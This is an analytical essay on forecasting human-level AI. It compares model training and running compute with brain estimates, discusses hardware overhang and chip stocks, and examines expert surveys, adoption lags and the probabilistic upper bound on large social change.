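*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* accepts the approach but expresses doubt that forecasters can learn much from it. The estimates of training computation covered more than 20 orders of magnitude. Cotra also used a single number for each of the later trends, so her final distribution left out her uncertainty about them. Before 2020, the critic had expected advanced AI in very roughly 10 to 100 years, and the report did little to narrow that range.

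The effect of this uncertainty depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows 3.6-fold a year, going from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP takes 47 years. At 10.7-fold a year it takes 25, though nobody could sustain such growth that long. A thousandfold error in the anchors moves the date by about five years at the lower rate and three at the higher. The growth rate applies to the entire distance, which is why Cotra's error about algorithms made the forecast so much less accurate.

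The critic was right that the later trends needed wider ranges, but expected wider ranges to make the date later. The critic gave an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic, because prices had recently been halving only every three and a half years. At the recent rate of 49% more computation per dollar each year, prices halve every 1.7 years, which is faster than Cotra assumed. A commenter on the critique had pointed out that more uncertainty makes both early and late dates more likely. According to Alexander, Cotra's distribution gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's median forecast.

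### Current models compared with the brain

Developers have already trained models with more computation than the lifetime anchor requires, though GPT-3 used only about a tenth of that amount. Kaplan's figure for most of the 2026 Claude models is less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a limit 100 times the anchor. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said some of the models used much less and outsiders had generally guessed too high.

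Anthropic has not published how much computation its models use when they run, but outsiders can estimate it from a model's size. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and engineers call these the active parameters. Each active parameter takes about two FLOP per token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, because the learning procedure must also work out how to adjust the parameter:

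training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

running FLOP/s ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

The cost of running a model therefore depends mostly on its active parameters and on the memory it needs for the text it is processing, as Vladimir_Nesov points out in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*.

Replying to backslashN, Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters and trained on about 60 tokens for each, which would mean 27 trillion tokens and about 7×10²⁵ FLOP. He lowered his earlier guesses of 650 billion parameters and 3×10²⁶ FLOP to fit Kaplan's disclosure.

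If a model of this size writes 50 tokens a second, perhaps ten times as fast as people read, it runs at

2 × 4.5×10¹¹ × 50 = 4.5×10¹³ FLOP/s

This is less than a twentieth of 10¹⁵. Nesov also guessed the training computation of Fable 5, a larger Claude model, and of a model that Anthropic plans to begin training in January 2027. The table gives estimates of their running computation, assuming the same 60 tokens per parameter.

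| Model | Training FLOP (guess) | Human lifetimes, at 10²⁴ FLOP each | FLOP/s at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 models | 7×10²⁵ | 70 | 4.5×10¹³ |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3×10²⁶ | 300 | 9×10¹³ |
| Planned 2027 model | 1.5×10²⁷ | 1,500 | 2×10¹⁴ |

By these estimates, current models already run on less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and were trained with far more computation than a human brain does in a lifetime. Even if the Opus models had ten times as many active parameters as Nesov thinks, one copy would still run on less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

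The estimates leave out some of the computation. A model reads the tokens of a long document much faster than it writes, and looking back over a long text takes extra computation. Chips also run below their top speed in practice, so a copy needs more hardware than one would calculate from its FLOP/s alone. Models that reason before they answer may write ten tokens for each one the user sees, an example ratio from Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*. At that ratio, a user would get only five tokens a second, close to reading speed.

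The comparison also depends on the estimate of the brain's computation. If the brain performs 10¹³ FLOP/s, an Opus model uses over four times as much when it runs. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a lifetime of learning takes 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than most Claude models have used in training.

A person's brain works at the same speed during about 32 years of learning as it does afterward. An Opus model writing 50 tokens a second would have to run for about 50,000 years to use as much computation as its training did. This difference does not depend on the estimate of the brain's computing power.

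#### Why training grows faster than running

Developers usually train larger models on more text. If model size and the amount of text both grow tenfold, training takes a hundred times as much computation, but running the model takes only ten times as much. In the table, the planned 2027 model takes about 20 times as much computation to train as an Opus model but only four or five times as much to run.

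Developers can also spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run, by training a smaller model on more text than would be best if training were the only cost. This saves money overall if enough customers use the model. Epoch AI explains that models also became smaller because researchers found in 2022 that earlier ones had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on, a finding known as the Chinchilla scaling law. When models reason at length before answering, running them takes up a larger share of the total computation.

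In the hardware argument, the price of a brain's worth of computing is therefore the wrong price to use for training. One H100 would take more than 2,000 years to train an Opus model, even at full speed, so developers use tens of thousands of chips for a few months. At $2.74 an hour per chip, with each chip running at 40% of its top speed, the training run would cost about $140 million. No employer would pay that to replace one worker, but the developer pays it only once. Spread over 100,000 running copies, it comes to $1,400 each.

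A training run is therefore affordable if a large company or a government can pay for it, while the cost of running each copy has to compete with a wage. The $140 million also leaves out researchers' salaries, failed attempts and the many smaller experiments that come before a large training run.

### How much people learn from less

An Opus model that trained on 27 trillion tokens would have processed about 20 trillion words. Someone who read or listened at 250 words a minute, 16 hours a day, for 20 years would take in fewer than two billion. The model would have processed more than 10,000 times as many words as that person, and most people encounter far fewer than two billion. Physical skills may show a similar gap. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* asks in its subtitle how teenagers learn to drive 10,000 times faster than Waymo, the self-driving car company.

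These comparisons exaggerate the difference in some ways. Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch, and a new driver has spent years walking around and watching traffic. A language model learns about medicine, law and dozens of languages, more than any person could learn in 20 years. People also begin with a brain that evolution has shaped, although the genome can't contain much detailed knowledge. Its three billion letters hold about 750 megabytes, far less than the parameters of a large model.

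The gap still shows that a system can learn a lot from far less data than current models use. If engineers found a way to train an Opus-sized model on a ten-thousandth of the text, reading each token once, a single H100 at full speed could do it in less than three months. Training would then hardly depend on large amounts of hardware.

But learning from less data does not necessarily take that much less computation. The brain may do a lot of computation on each experience, for example by replaying it later. If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP, only about 70 times less than Nesov's estimate for training an Opus model. If it runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a lifetime takes slightly more than that estimate. People's clearest advantage is that they need less data, and they may have little or no advantage in computation.

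So far, developers have mostly found better data instead of closing this gap. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of public training methods and text collections from different years. From 2019 to 2025, better text reduced the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, while better models and training methods reduced it only 3.7-fold. They tested only the first stage of training, on fairly easy questions and with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the balance may differ for the largest models.

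The supply of text may also limit larger training runs. The Chinchilla experiments found that about 20 tokens per parameter was best, and Meta's later Llama 3 tests found 40. *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that 240 might be best for models that use only a small share of their parameters at a time. At that ratio, a run of 4×10²⁷ FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contained about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, including junk.

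More hardware alone can't make up for missing data. Davidson expects AI to have an advantage at tasks where developers can collect many examples or easily check the answers, and other tasks to be much harder. A company can generate millions of programming exercises and test the results automatically, but it can't observe millions of completed careers in management. For work like that, human-level AI may not arrive until software can learn from fewer examples, even if the hardware to train it is already affordable.

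## What follows if the hardware is there first

Manufacturers keep making chips while researchers work on the missing software, so if the software takes long enough, there may be far more hardware than the first human-level AI needs. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody develops the software for the first one. If the owners then switch that hardware to AI, many such systems will soon be running.

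If instead the software is ready while hardware is still expensive, the first human-level AI might need a whole supercomputer, and such systems would stay rare until computing became cheaper.

Some people use the term more loosely. *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that when its author asked friends what it meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Hardware that could run only one copy would meet this definition, whereas AI Impacts' definition requires enough to run many.

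### Shulman and Sandberg's argument

Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), and Anders Sandberg, who had worked on the brain emulation estimates with Bostrom, connected the overhang to the date of human-level AI. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, started from a common version of the hardware argument:

1. Within several decades, cheap computers will have more processing power than the brain.
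2. Once they do, researchers will probably develop human-level software within another two decades.
3. Human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg summarised the talk he and his co-author gave on the paper. He added the premise that human-level AI will lead to an intelligence explosion, or singularity. He found this moderately plausible because people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and because human brains did not evolve to do AI research.

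Critics usually attack the second premise, since people can have a fast computer without knowing how to program it. Sandberg thought they had a point. Hardware had improved about a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but AI had not improved nearly as much. He suspected that progress depended on rare ideas that had to come one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't achieve what 1,000 people could in ten.

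Shulman and Sandberg then asked what would follow if hardware were the bottleneck, and if software were. In both cases they assumed that more hardware lets an AI do more intellectual work, because its owner can run it faster, make it larger or run more copies.

If computers match the brain before researchers know how to build human-level AI, hardware will keep improving while they work on the software. By the time they succeed, they will be able to run many copies at once, or a few very fast ones. If hardware is the bottleneck instead, somebody will build the first human-level AI as soon as the largest affordable machine can run it. That machine will have little capacity left for a second copy, so the number of copies can grow only as fast as hardware improves.

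The longer the software lags behind the hardware, the more copies of the AI a project can run at the start. Suppose a project has a fixed hardware budget, and computing power per dollar keeps growing at its recent rate of 49% a year. If the software is ready as soon as the budget covers one copy, the project starts with one copy. If the software takes ten years longer, the project starts with about 54. After a twenty-year delay, it starts with about 2,900.

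Shulman and Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect human-level AI to arrive early and its effects to build up gradually, while pessimists should expect it to arrive late and have abrupt effects. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late arrival with gradual effects.

Sandberg considered an abrupt arrival dangerous. After decades of disappointing results, most societies would be unprepared, there would be little time to make the systems safe, and the leading teams would be tempted to neglect safety to stay ahead. One remedy would be to speed up software research so that AI arrives before much spare hardware has accumulated, but he expected this to be very hard. Another would be to slow down hardware development, but he doubted that anyone would want to do that.

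### Why a late arrival could still be gradual

The argument assumes that the software is either missing or finished, but developers can often use extra hardware to make up for inefficient software. If a program that needs 1,000 times the brain's computation is easier to invent than an efficient one, somebody will probably run it as soon as they can afford the hardware. The first human-level AI would then use all the hardware its developer had, even if it arrived long after computers matched the brain. A large overhang is likely only if extra hardware cannot make up for the missing idea.

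Results on individual tests fit this pattern. On ARC-AGI-1, for example, a good score at first cost far more with AI than with a person, but the AI's cost fell steeply within a year. If the first human-level AI cost 1,000 times as much as a worker, and its price fell five- to tenfold a year, it would be rare for three to four years, until it cost the same as the worker.

An early arrival could also be less gradual than Shulman and Sandberg expected, because developers can run more copies of the AI by improving its software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers AI that finds much better software for existing chips, without waiting for factories to make new ones. An initial hardware shortage might therefore not last long.

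### The hardware left over from training

In their argument, Shulman and Sandberg say little about training, which now takes far more hardware than running a single copy of the trained system. When training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run many copies. This creates an overhang even if the software arrives without delay.

*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) gives an example. Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on a cluster of about 24,000 H100s. One H100 can produce about 2,000 tokens a second with that model. If each copy needs 40 tokens a second, the cluster can run

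24,000 × 2,000 / 40 = 1.2 million copies

A more general formula uses the fact that training takes about three times as many FLOP per token as running. Dividing the speed of the training cluster by the speed each copy needs gives

copies = 3 × training tokens / (training time in seconds × tokens per second for each copy)

The number of copies a training cluster can run doesn't depend on the size of the model. If an Opus model trained on 27 trillion tokens over three months, and each copy writes 50 tokens a second, the same cluster can run about 200,000 copies. In practice the number would be lower, because chips use less of their top speed when they generate text. If they reached 10% of it, compared with 40% during training, the cluster could run about 50,000 copies.

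This overhang would be much smaller if AI could learn as people do. If training took only as much computation as a brain performs in 32 years, a developer would need hardware equal to 128 brains to finish in three months. That hardware could then run 128 copies of the AI.

The post predicts that a million human-level copies working together could amount to a superintelligence. Several readers doubted this. One pointed out that the world already has eight billion human minds, and another said that identical copies would have the same weaknesses. The author replied that the copies could learn from each other much faster than people do, because developers can train the model on new material once and send the update to every copy.

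### The world's chips as a number of brains

A developer might also obtain chips that others are using, so the largest possible overhang depends on the world's whole stock. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps only 16 million of these were running, because buyers need time to install them. The count compares chips by their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. A Google TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

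The stock grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's data. It started from about 12 million, so it must have reached roughly 31 million by mid-2026.

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits, so the number of brains the stock could match is

brains = H100-equivalents × 10¹⁵ / FLOP/s per brain

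The table also includes OpenAI because the computing power one developer can use matters more for the first human-level AI than the global supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

| Brain estimate, in FLOP/s | OpenAI, end of 2025 | World, end of 2025 | World, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
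| 10¹⁵ | 1.7 million brains | 20 million | 31 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 17,000 | 200,000 | 310,000 |
| 10²¹ | about 2 | 20 | 31 |

If 8-bit arithmetic is precise enough, all these numbers roughly double. If memory is the limit, they could be far too high.

If matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the potential overhang is large, though small compared with humanity. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would match 20 million brains. Working day and night, those would put in as many hours as 84 million people on a 40-hour week, or between 2% and 3% of the world's workers. If it takes 10²¹ FLOP/s, there is hardly any overhang, because the same chips would match only 20 brains.

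#### Counting workers instead of brains

The number of copies depends on how much computation the software needs, which may differ from how much the brain performs. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that number for an existing model, GPT-5. It estimates that GPT-5 produces about 19 trillion tokens a day, and compares that output with a person's work in two ways.

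The first estimate uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute. That comes to about 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day, so GPT-5's output equaled that of 80 million people. The second estimate uses software tasks that take a person an hour, on which GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens. By that measure, it did the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

Combining the two estimates gives a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing the same computing power by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, an estimate for the brain, gives only about 100,000 workers. GPT-5 therefore seems to need less computation than a brain for the work it can do. But Epoch AI counts only tasks that AI can already perform, and the remaining tasks may need much more computation.

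### Few of the chips are idle

An overhang requires only chips that their owners could switch to other work, even if those chips are already in use. Few chips seem to have been idle in 2026. Owners normally rent out unused chips, which would push rents down if there were enough of them, but rents rose. Asianet Newsable reported figures showing that by October, every type of chip Andreessen Horowitz tracked cost between 9% and 143% more to rent than it would have if its value had fallen steadily over six years.

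AI companies also had trouble serving their customers. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* describes frequent outages at Anthropic and new usage limits at several companies in early 2026. Companies' use of OpenAI's models through its API rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion by the end of March 2026.

There may have been more spare computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips, about 40% of total computing power, could have produced 20 billion tokens a second if they ran a large open-weight model and answered fairly short requests. With the very long requests common in work by AI agents, they could have produced only 500 million. Demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

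Demand was also growing about tenfold a year, while capacity was growing 3.4-fold. At those rates, even a fivefold surplus would disappear in about 18 months.

#### Bidding for chips

A developer of human-level AI would therefore have to outbid the people who already use the chips. If one H100 could do the work of a $100-an-hour employee, a customer could pay far more than the October rent and still save money, but if the work took 100 H100s, the employee would be cheaper. High rents make an overhang smaller but do not rule it out.

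A few companies own most AI chips, which could make it faster to switch the chips to human-level AI once it exists. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. They could redirect a large share of it with a few decisions, although they have contracts with customers who need the chips for other things.

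The developers also have chips that do not serve customers. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training, so it could have switched the equivalent of more than 800,000 H100s to running a new system without taking chips from its products.

Taking chips away from existing users can be slower. OpenAI decided to close its video generator Sora partly to free computing power for programming and business tools. It planned to shut the app in April 2026 but keep the service for outside developers running until September.

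Once a developer has outbid the other users, further growth depends on manufacturing more chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that production cannot suddenly jump because several suppliers have to expand together. TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips, three companies make most of their memory, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most complex machines used to print the circuits. The research firm TrendForce expects memory to remain scarce through 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*.

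### From the first system to a million copies

An overhang would shorten the lag between human-level AI and its social effects, because developers could put many copies to work without waiting for new chips. Copying also avoids the years it takes to train another human specialist.

Suppose a social change requires a million copies of a human-level AI. If running one copy initially takes all of the developer's hardware, and that hardware grows 2.6-fold a year, reaching a million copies takes about 14 years. If better software also cuts the computation per copy threefold each year, it takes less than seven. But if the developer can run 200,000 copies as soon as training ends, the wait falls to about 20 months with hardware growth alone, or nine months with hardware and software improvements. An overhang of a million copies would remove this part of the lag, but other causes of delay, such as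 regulation, could remain.

The number of copies needed depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI notes that 7 million digital workers would be few compared with the world's workforce, but that the leading AI companies have only about 10,000 employees in total. There could therefore be enough copies to transform AI research long before there were enough to do most of the world's work.

The number of running copies might not jump when human-level AI arrives, because AI companies already run so many copies of weaker models. They could replace these with the new system on the same chips if it didn't need much more computation. Society would then notice a sudden increase in what the copies could do.

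Replacing all human labour would take far more chips than exist today, even if one H100 could match a brain. If the stock of chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it could supply as many hours of work as all the world's workers by about the end of 2029, or by about 2034 if matching a brain took 100 H100s. But Epoch AI expects annual spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. It doubts that such rapid growth can continue for many years unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

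## What it means for human-level AI to be an upper bound

A new technology changes society only after people put it to use, which takes time. AI Impacts does not mention this delay when it calls human-level AI an upper bound on the date of some large changes. With the delay included, the claim is:

If human-level AI is sufficient for a change, the change comes no later than the arrival of human-level AI plus a lag.

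Human-level AI is sufficient for a change if the change will follow without further invention. For example, if human-level AI at human cost arrives in 2040, and employers take at most eight years to give most office work to machines, then machines will do most office work by 2048 at the latest.

Some changes have no lag because they are part of the definition of human-level AI. For example, machines can do AI research as well as people on the day it arrives. For most other changes, a forecaster who ignores the lag will set the deadline too early.

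The claim limits the date of a change but not its size, so a forecaster can't use it to work out how far wages will fall or how many people will lose their jobs. The forecaster has to specify the change in advance, and a larger one, such as machines doing all office work instead of half of it, will usually have a longer lag.

The upper bound also applies only to changes that human-level AI is enough to bring about. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might progress beyond human level, even AI far more capable than people might not be able to cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate. A date for human-level AI is therefore not an upper bound on the date of a cure for ageing.

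### The bound as a probability

Nobody knows the date of human-level AI or the length of the lag, so a forecaster needs a version of the claim that works with probabilities:

P(change by t) ≥ P(human-level AI by t − L) − P(lag longer than L)

Here t is a year, and L is the number of years the forecaster allows for the lag. Suppose there is a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 10% chance that the lag is longer than five years. Then

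P(change by 2045) ≥ 50% − 10% = 40%

An example with 100 equally likely futures shows why the formula subtracts. Human-level AI arrives by 2040 in 50 of them, and the lag is longer than five years in ten of the 100. At worst, all ten are among the 50, so the change comes by 2045 in at least 40 futures.

If the lag does not depend on when AI arrives, only five of the 50 futures have a long lag, and the probability is at least 45%. The worst case matters more if long lags are more common when AI arrives early. They might be, because AI that arrives while hardware is scarce can run in only a few copies at first.

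The forecaster can try several values of L and keep the highest result. A larger L makes the lag less likely to exceed L, but it also leaves less time for human-level AI to arrive. If the forecaster above gives a 35% chance to human-level AI by 2035 and a 2% chance to a lag of more than ten years, the minimum for 2045 is 33%, so the five-year allowance is more useful.

### Why the bound gives no earliest date

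The 40% is a minimum. Weaker AI or something else might cause the change by 2040 even if human-level AI has not arrived by then, so the true probability could be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

A forecaster who moves the predicted date of human-level AI from 2040 to 2060 has to move the deadline for large social change by 20 years, but not necessarily the expected date of that change. If weaker AI was going to cause the change in 2035, it still can.

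Experts seem to expect large effects from AI before it reaches human level. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from AI specialists, economists and others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, the panel's experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least comparable to agriculture's. Their median answers to another question imply only about a 20% chance that most of the panel will agree by 2039 that AGI exists. The comparison is loose, since one figure is an average and the other comes from medians, and the panel might be slow to recognise AGI.

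### What a hardware date adds

Human-level AI could come before or after human-level hardware, depending on the software, so the hardware date is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the AI date. It doesn't bound the date of large social change either. The change could come later than the hardware, because hardware alone isn't enough to cause it, or earlier, because AI that needs less hardware or is less capable than a person might cause it.

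A forecaster can get a bound only by adding an assumption about software. If software never uses hardware more efficiently than the brain does, human-level AI at the cost of human labor can't come before human-level hardware. That still gives no earliest date for large social change, unless the forecaster also assumes that nothing less than human-level AI could cause it.

To set a latest date for large social change, a forecaster has to assume that the software for human-level AI will follow the hardware within a certain time. In their version of the hardware argument, Shulman and Sandberg allowed two decades. If $100 an hour has bought a brain's worth of computation since 2018, as chip prices imply for a brain that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, human-level AI would arrive by 2038. If the social change followed within five years, it would come by 2043. But the two decades are a guess about software,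 and better data on chips or brains would not make that guess more reliable.

### Forecasts of human-level AI

Surveys of researchers can be used to estimate the date of human-level AI directly. AI Impacts carried out the latest round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The 1,580 researchers whose answers it analysed gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, a milestone called HLMI. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, notes that the expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

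Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied. The sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its list from. The answers were also almost two years old when they were published.

LEAP's forecasts are newer, from April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI requires a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they ever agree, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

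These dates assume that the panel will agree before 2100, so a forecaster has to multiply the probabilities by 80%, the chance that it will, before using them in the bound. This gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The panel's superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, gave the same 80% chance and a median date of 2047.

Individual forecasters are often more optimistic. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs, and gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

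| Forecast | Milestone | Chance and date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2098 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms professionals at non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | 40% by 2050 |
| Alexander | AI can do 90% of knowledge work jobs | 50% by 2034 |

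By looser definitions, AGI may already exist. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. About 22% thought such a system already existed, and another 24% expected one within two years, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

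If those 22% are right, AGI in this sense has not yet been enough to automate most office work, either because that change needs more capable AI or because the lag between AGI and the change has not ended. Forecasters therefore have to check that a survey's milestone is sufficient for the change they are forecasting. For example, LEAP's AGI might be enough to automate accounting, but it doesn't have to be able to build a house.

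Forecasters also revise their dates. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks prominent forecasters who have published several dates for the automation of most cognitive work. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, and several then moved them later during 2025. All of the tracked forecasters who made a new forecast between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier again.

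Surveys may still put human-level AI too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. AI experts underestimated progress, and superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen within six months tended to take six to 18 months. This is a reason to move survey dates somewhat earlier, though errors about an 18-month period don't necessarily mean that forecasts for 2050 are wrong.

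### The gap between HLMI and full automation

A forecaster who uses AI Impacts' survey has to choose between two very different dates. HLMI concerns tasks, while "full automation of labor" concerns occupations. In every round, respondents expected full automation more than fifty years after HLMI:

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
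| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Respondents were told to consider only feasibility for both milestones, so neither date includes the time employers would take to adopt the technology, and slow adoption does not explain this gap.

The respondents thought full automation was much less likely than HLMI by any given year, which is hard to reconcile with the logic of the bound. If an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Full automation should then arrive no later than HLMI, and so be at least as likely by any given year.

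The two questions differed in more than their main wording. Grace and colleagues explain that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major disruption. Before answering the other question, people estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a difficult job just before giving a date could easily lead people to give a later one.

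Changing the format of the answer can also double the expected wait for the same milestone. In 2023, half of the respondents gave the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, and their answers put a 50% chance 17 years away. The other half gave the probability of HLMI by a given year, and their answers put a 50% chance 34 years away. This difference in format does not explain the gap between HLMI and full automation, because AI Impacts used both formats for each milestone and combined the results.

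The gap also depends on which probability is used. Respondents in 2023 gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037, only ten years later. The gap is large around the median and at higher probabilities.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the gap as an effect of framing, but it quotes an older and weaker definition of HLMI, in which AI does most professions as well as a typical person. A gap would be less surprising under that definition because the hardest professions would still be left, whereas the definition in AI Impacts' survey covers all of them.

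If respondents understood the two milestones as Grace and colleagues intended, wording and context probably explain most of the gap. Some respondents may instead have thought an occupation involves more than its separate tasks, such as responsibility for the result. Nobody has tested these explanations separately. Researchers could do so by giving both groups the same introduction and changing only "tasks" to "occupations".

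Until someone does, relying on either date alone is risky. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the answers to both questions. For the 2023 survey, this gives a 20% chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. With a 10% chance of a lag longer than five years, large social change then has at least a 10% chance of happening by 2053 and at least a 70% chance by 2108.

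### What makes up the lag

The lag depends on which date the forecaster counts from. If a survey gives the date when human-level AI becomes feasible, it may not have been built by then, so the lag has to include the time it takes to build it. If the date is for AI at any cost, the lag also has to include the time it takes for the price to fall to the human level.

That fall in price could be quick. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given test score has recently fallen five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a system that meets LEAP's definition at five times the human cost would match the human cost in about 8 to 12 months. If the price fell only because chips got cheaper, with 49% more computation per dollar each year, it would take about four years. Muehlhauser's definition of HLMI allows 10,000 times the human cost. A system that expensive would take four to six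 years to match the human cost at the faster rates, or 23 years with cheaper chips alone.

#### Adoption

Employers then have to learn what the AI can do, connect it to their systems and reorganise the work. The "diffusion gap" is Alexander's term for the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge work jobs and AI that does half of them. He compares it with the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them.

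Other technologies have also taken years to spread. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, notes that smartphones took about ten years to saturate their market after the iPhone launched. He thinks that even if AGI arrived in 2027, forecasts for 2030 that ignored it might still be fairly reliable, because companies would not deploy it everywhere at once and would face limits on infrastructure and supply chains.

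#### Robots, chips and laws

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the probability of each step needed for AGI to do most human work, including physical work, at less than $25 an hour by 2043. Each estimate assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded. They gave a 60% chance to cheap, good robots, 46% to a massive increase in the production of chips and power, and 70% each to avoiding delays from regulation and from war. They gave 90% or 95% each to avoiding delays from AI itself, from pandemics and from depressions.

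Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 10% chance of widespread deployment by 2043, even if researchers have already found the algorithms, made them learn fast enough and brought the running cost below $25 an hour. Including the probabilities of those three steps lowers the overall estimate to 0.4%.

Their estimate depends on a very high figure for the brain's computation, 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, which they used as a guide to what AGI would need. They said that manufacturing would be easy if AGI needed few chips and almost impossible if it needed a great many. If one H100 can run one AI worker, the existing stock of chips could already run tens of millions of them, and this part of the lag would be much shorter. The brain estimate can therefore affect the lag as well as the hardware date.

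The steps may also be less separate than multiplying their probabilities implies. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did try to allow for AGI speeding up the later steps, but a forecaster who expects AGI to be very good at designing robots and factories would give those steps higher probabilities.

#### Tasks that hold back the rest

Economists often model production as a set of tasks that are all necessary, so that the slowest ones limit the total. Suppose people spend a share h of their time on tasks that machines cannot do, and machines do the rest g times as fast. If every product needs the same mixture of tasks as before, total output rises by a factor of

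1 / (h + (1 − h)/g)

If machines do half the work 100 times as fast, output does not quite double. If they do 95% of it 100 times as fast, output rises about 17-fold, and it can't rise more than 20-fold however fast the machines become. People might buy more of what has become cheap, which would loosen the limit.

Human-level AI would remove the limit set by tasks that only people can do, but not delays that have little to do with labour. If developing a medicine takes seven years of research and three years of trials, AI that does the research 100 times as fast would reduce the total from ten years to slightly more than three. The trials would still take three years because more researchers, human or artificial, can't find out any sooner whether the medicine still works after that long.

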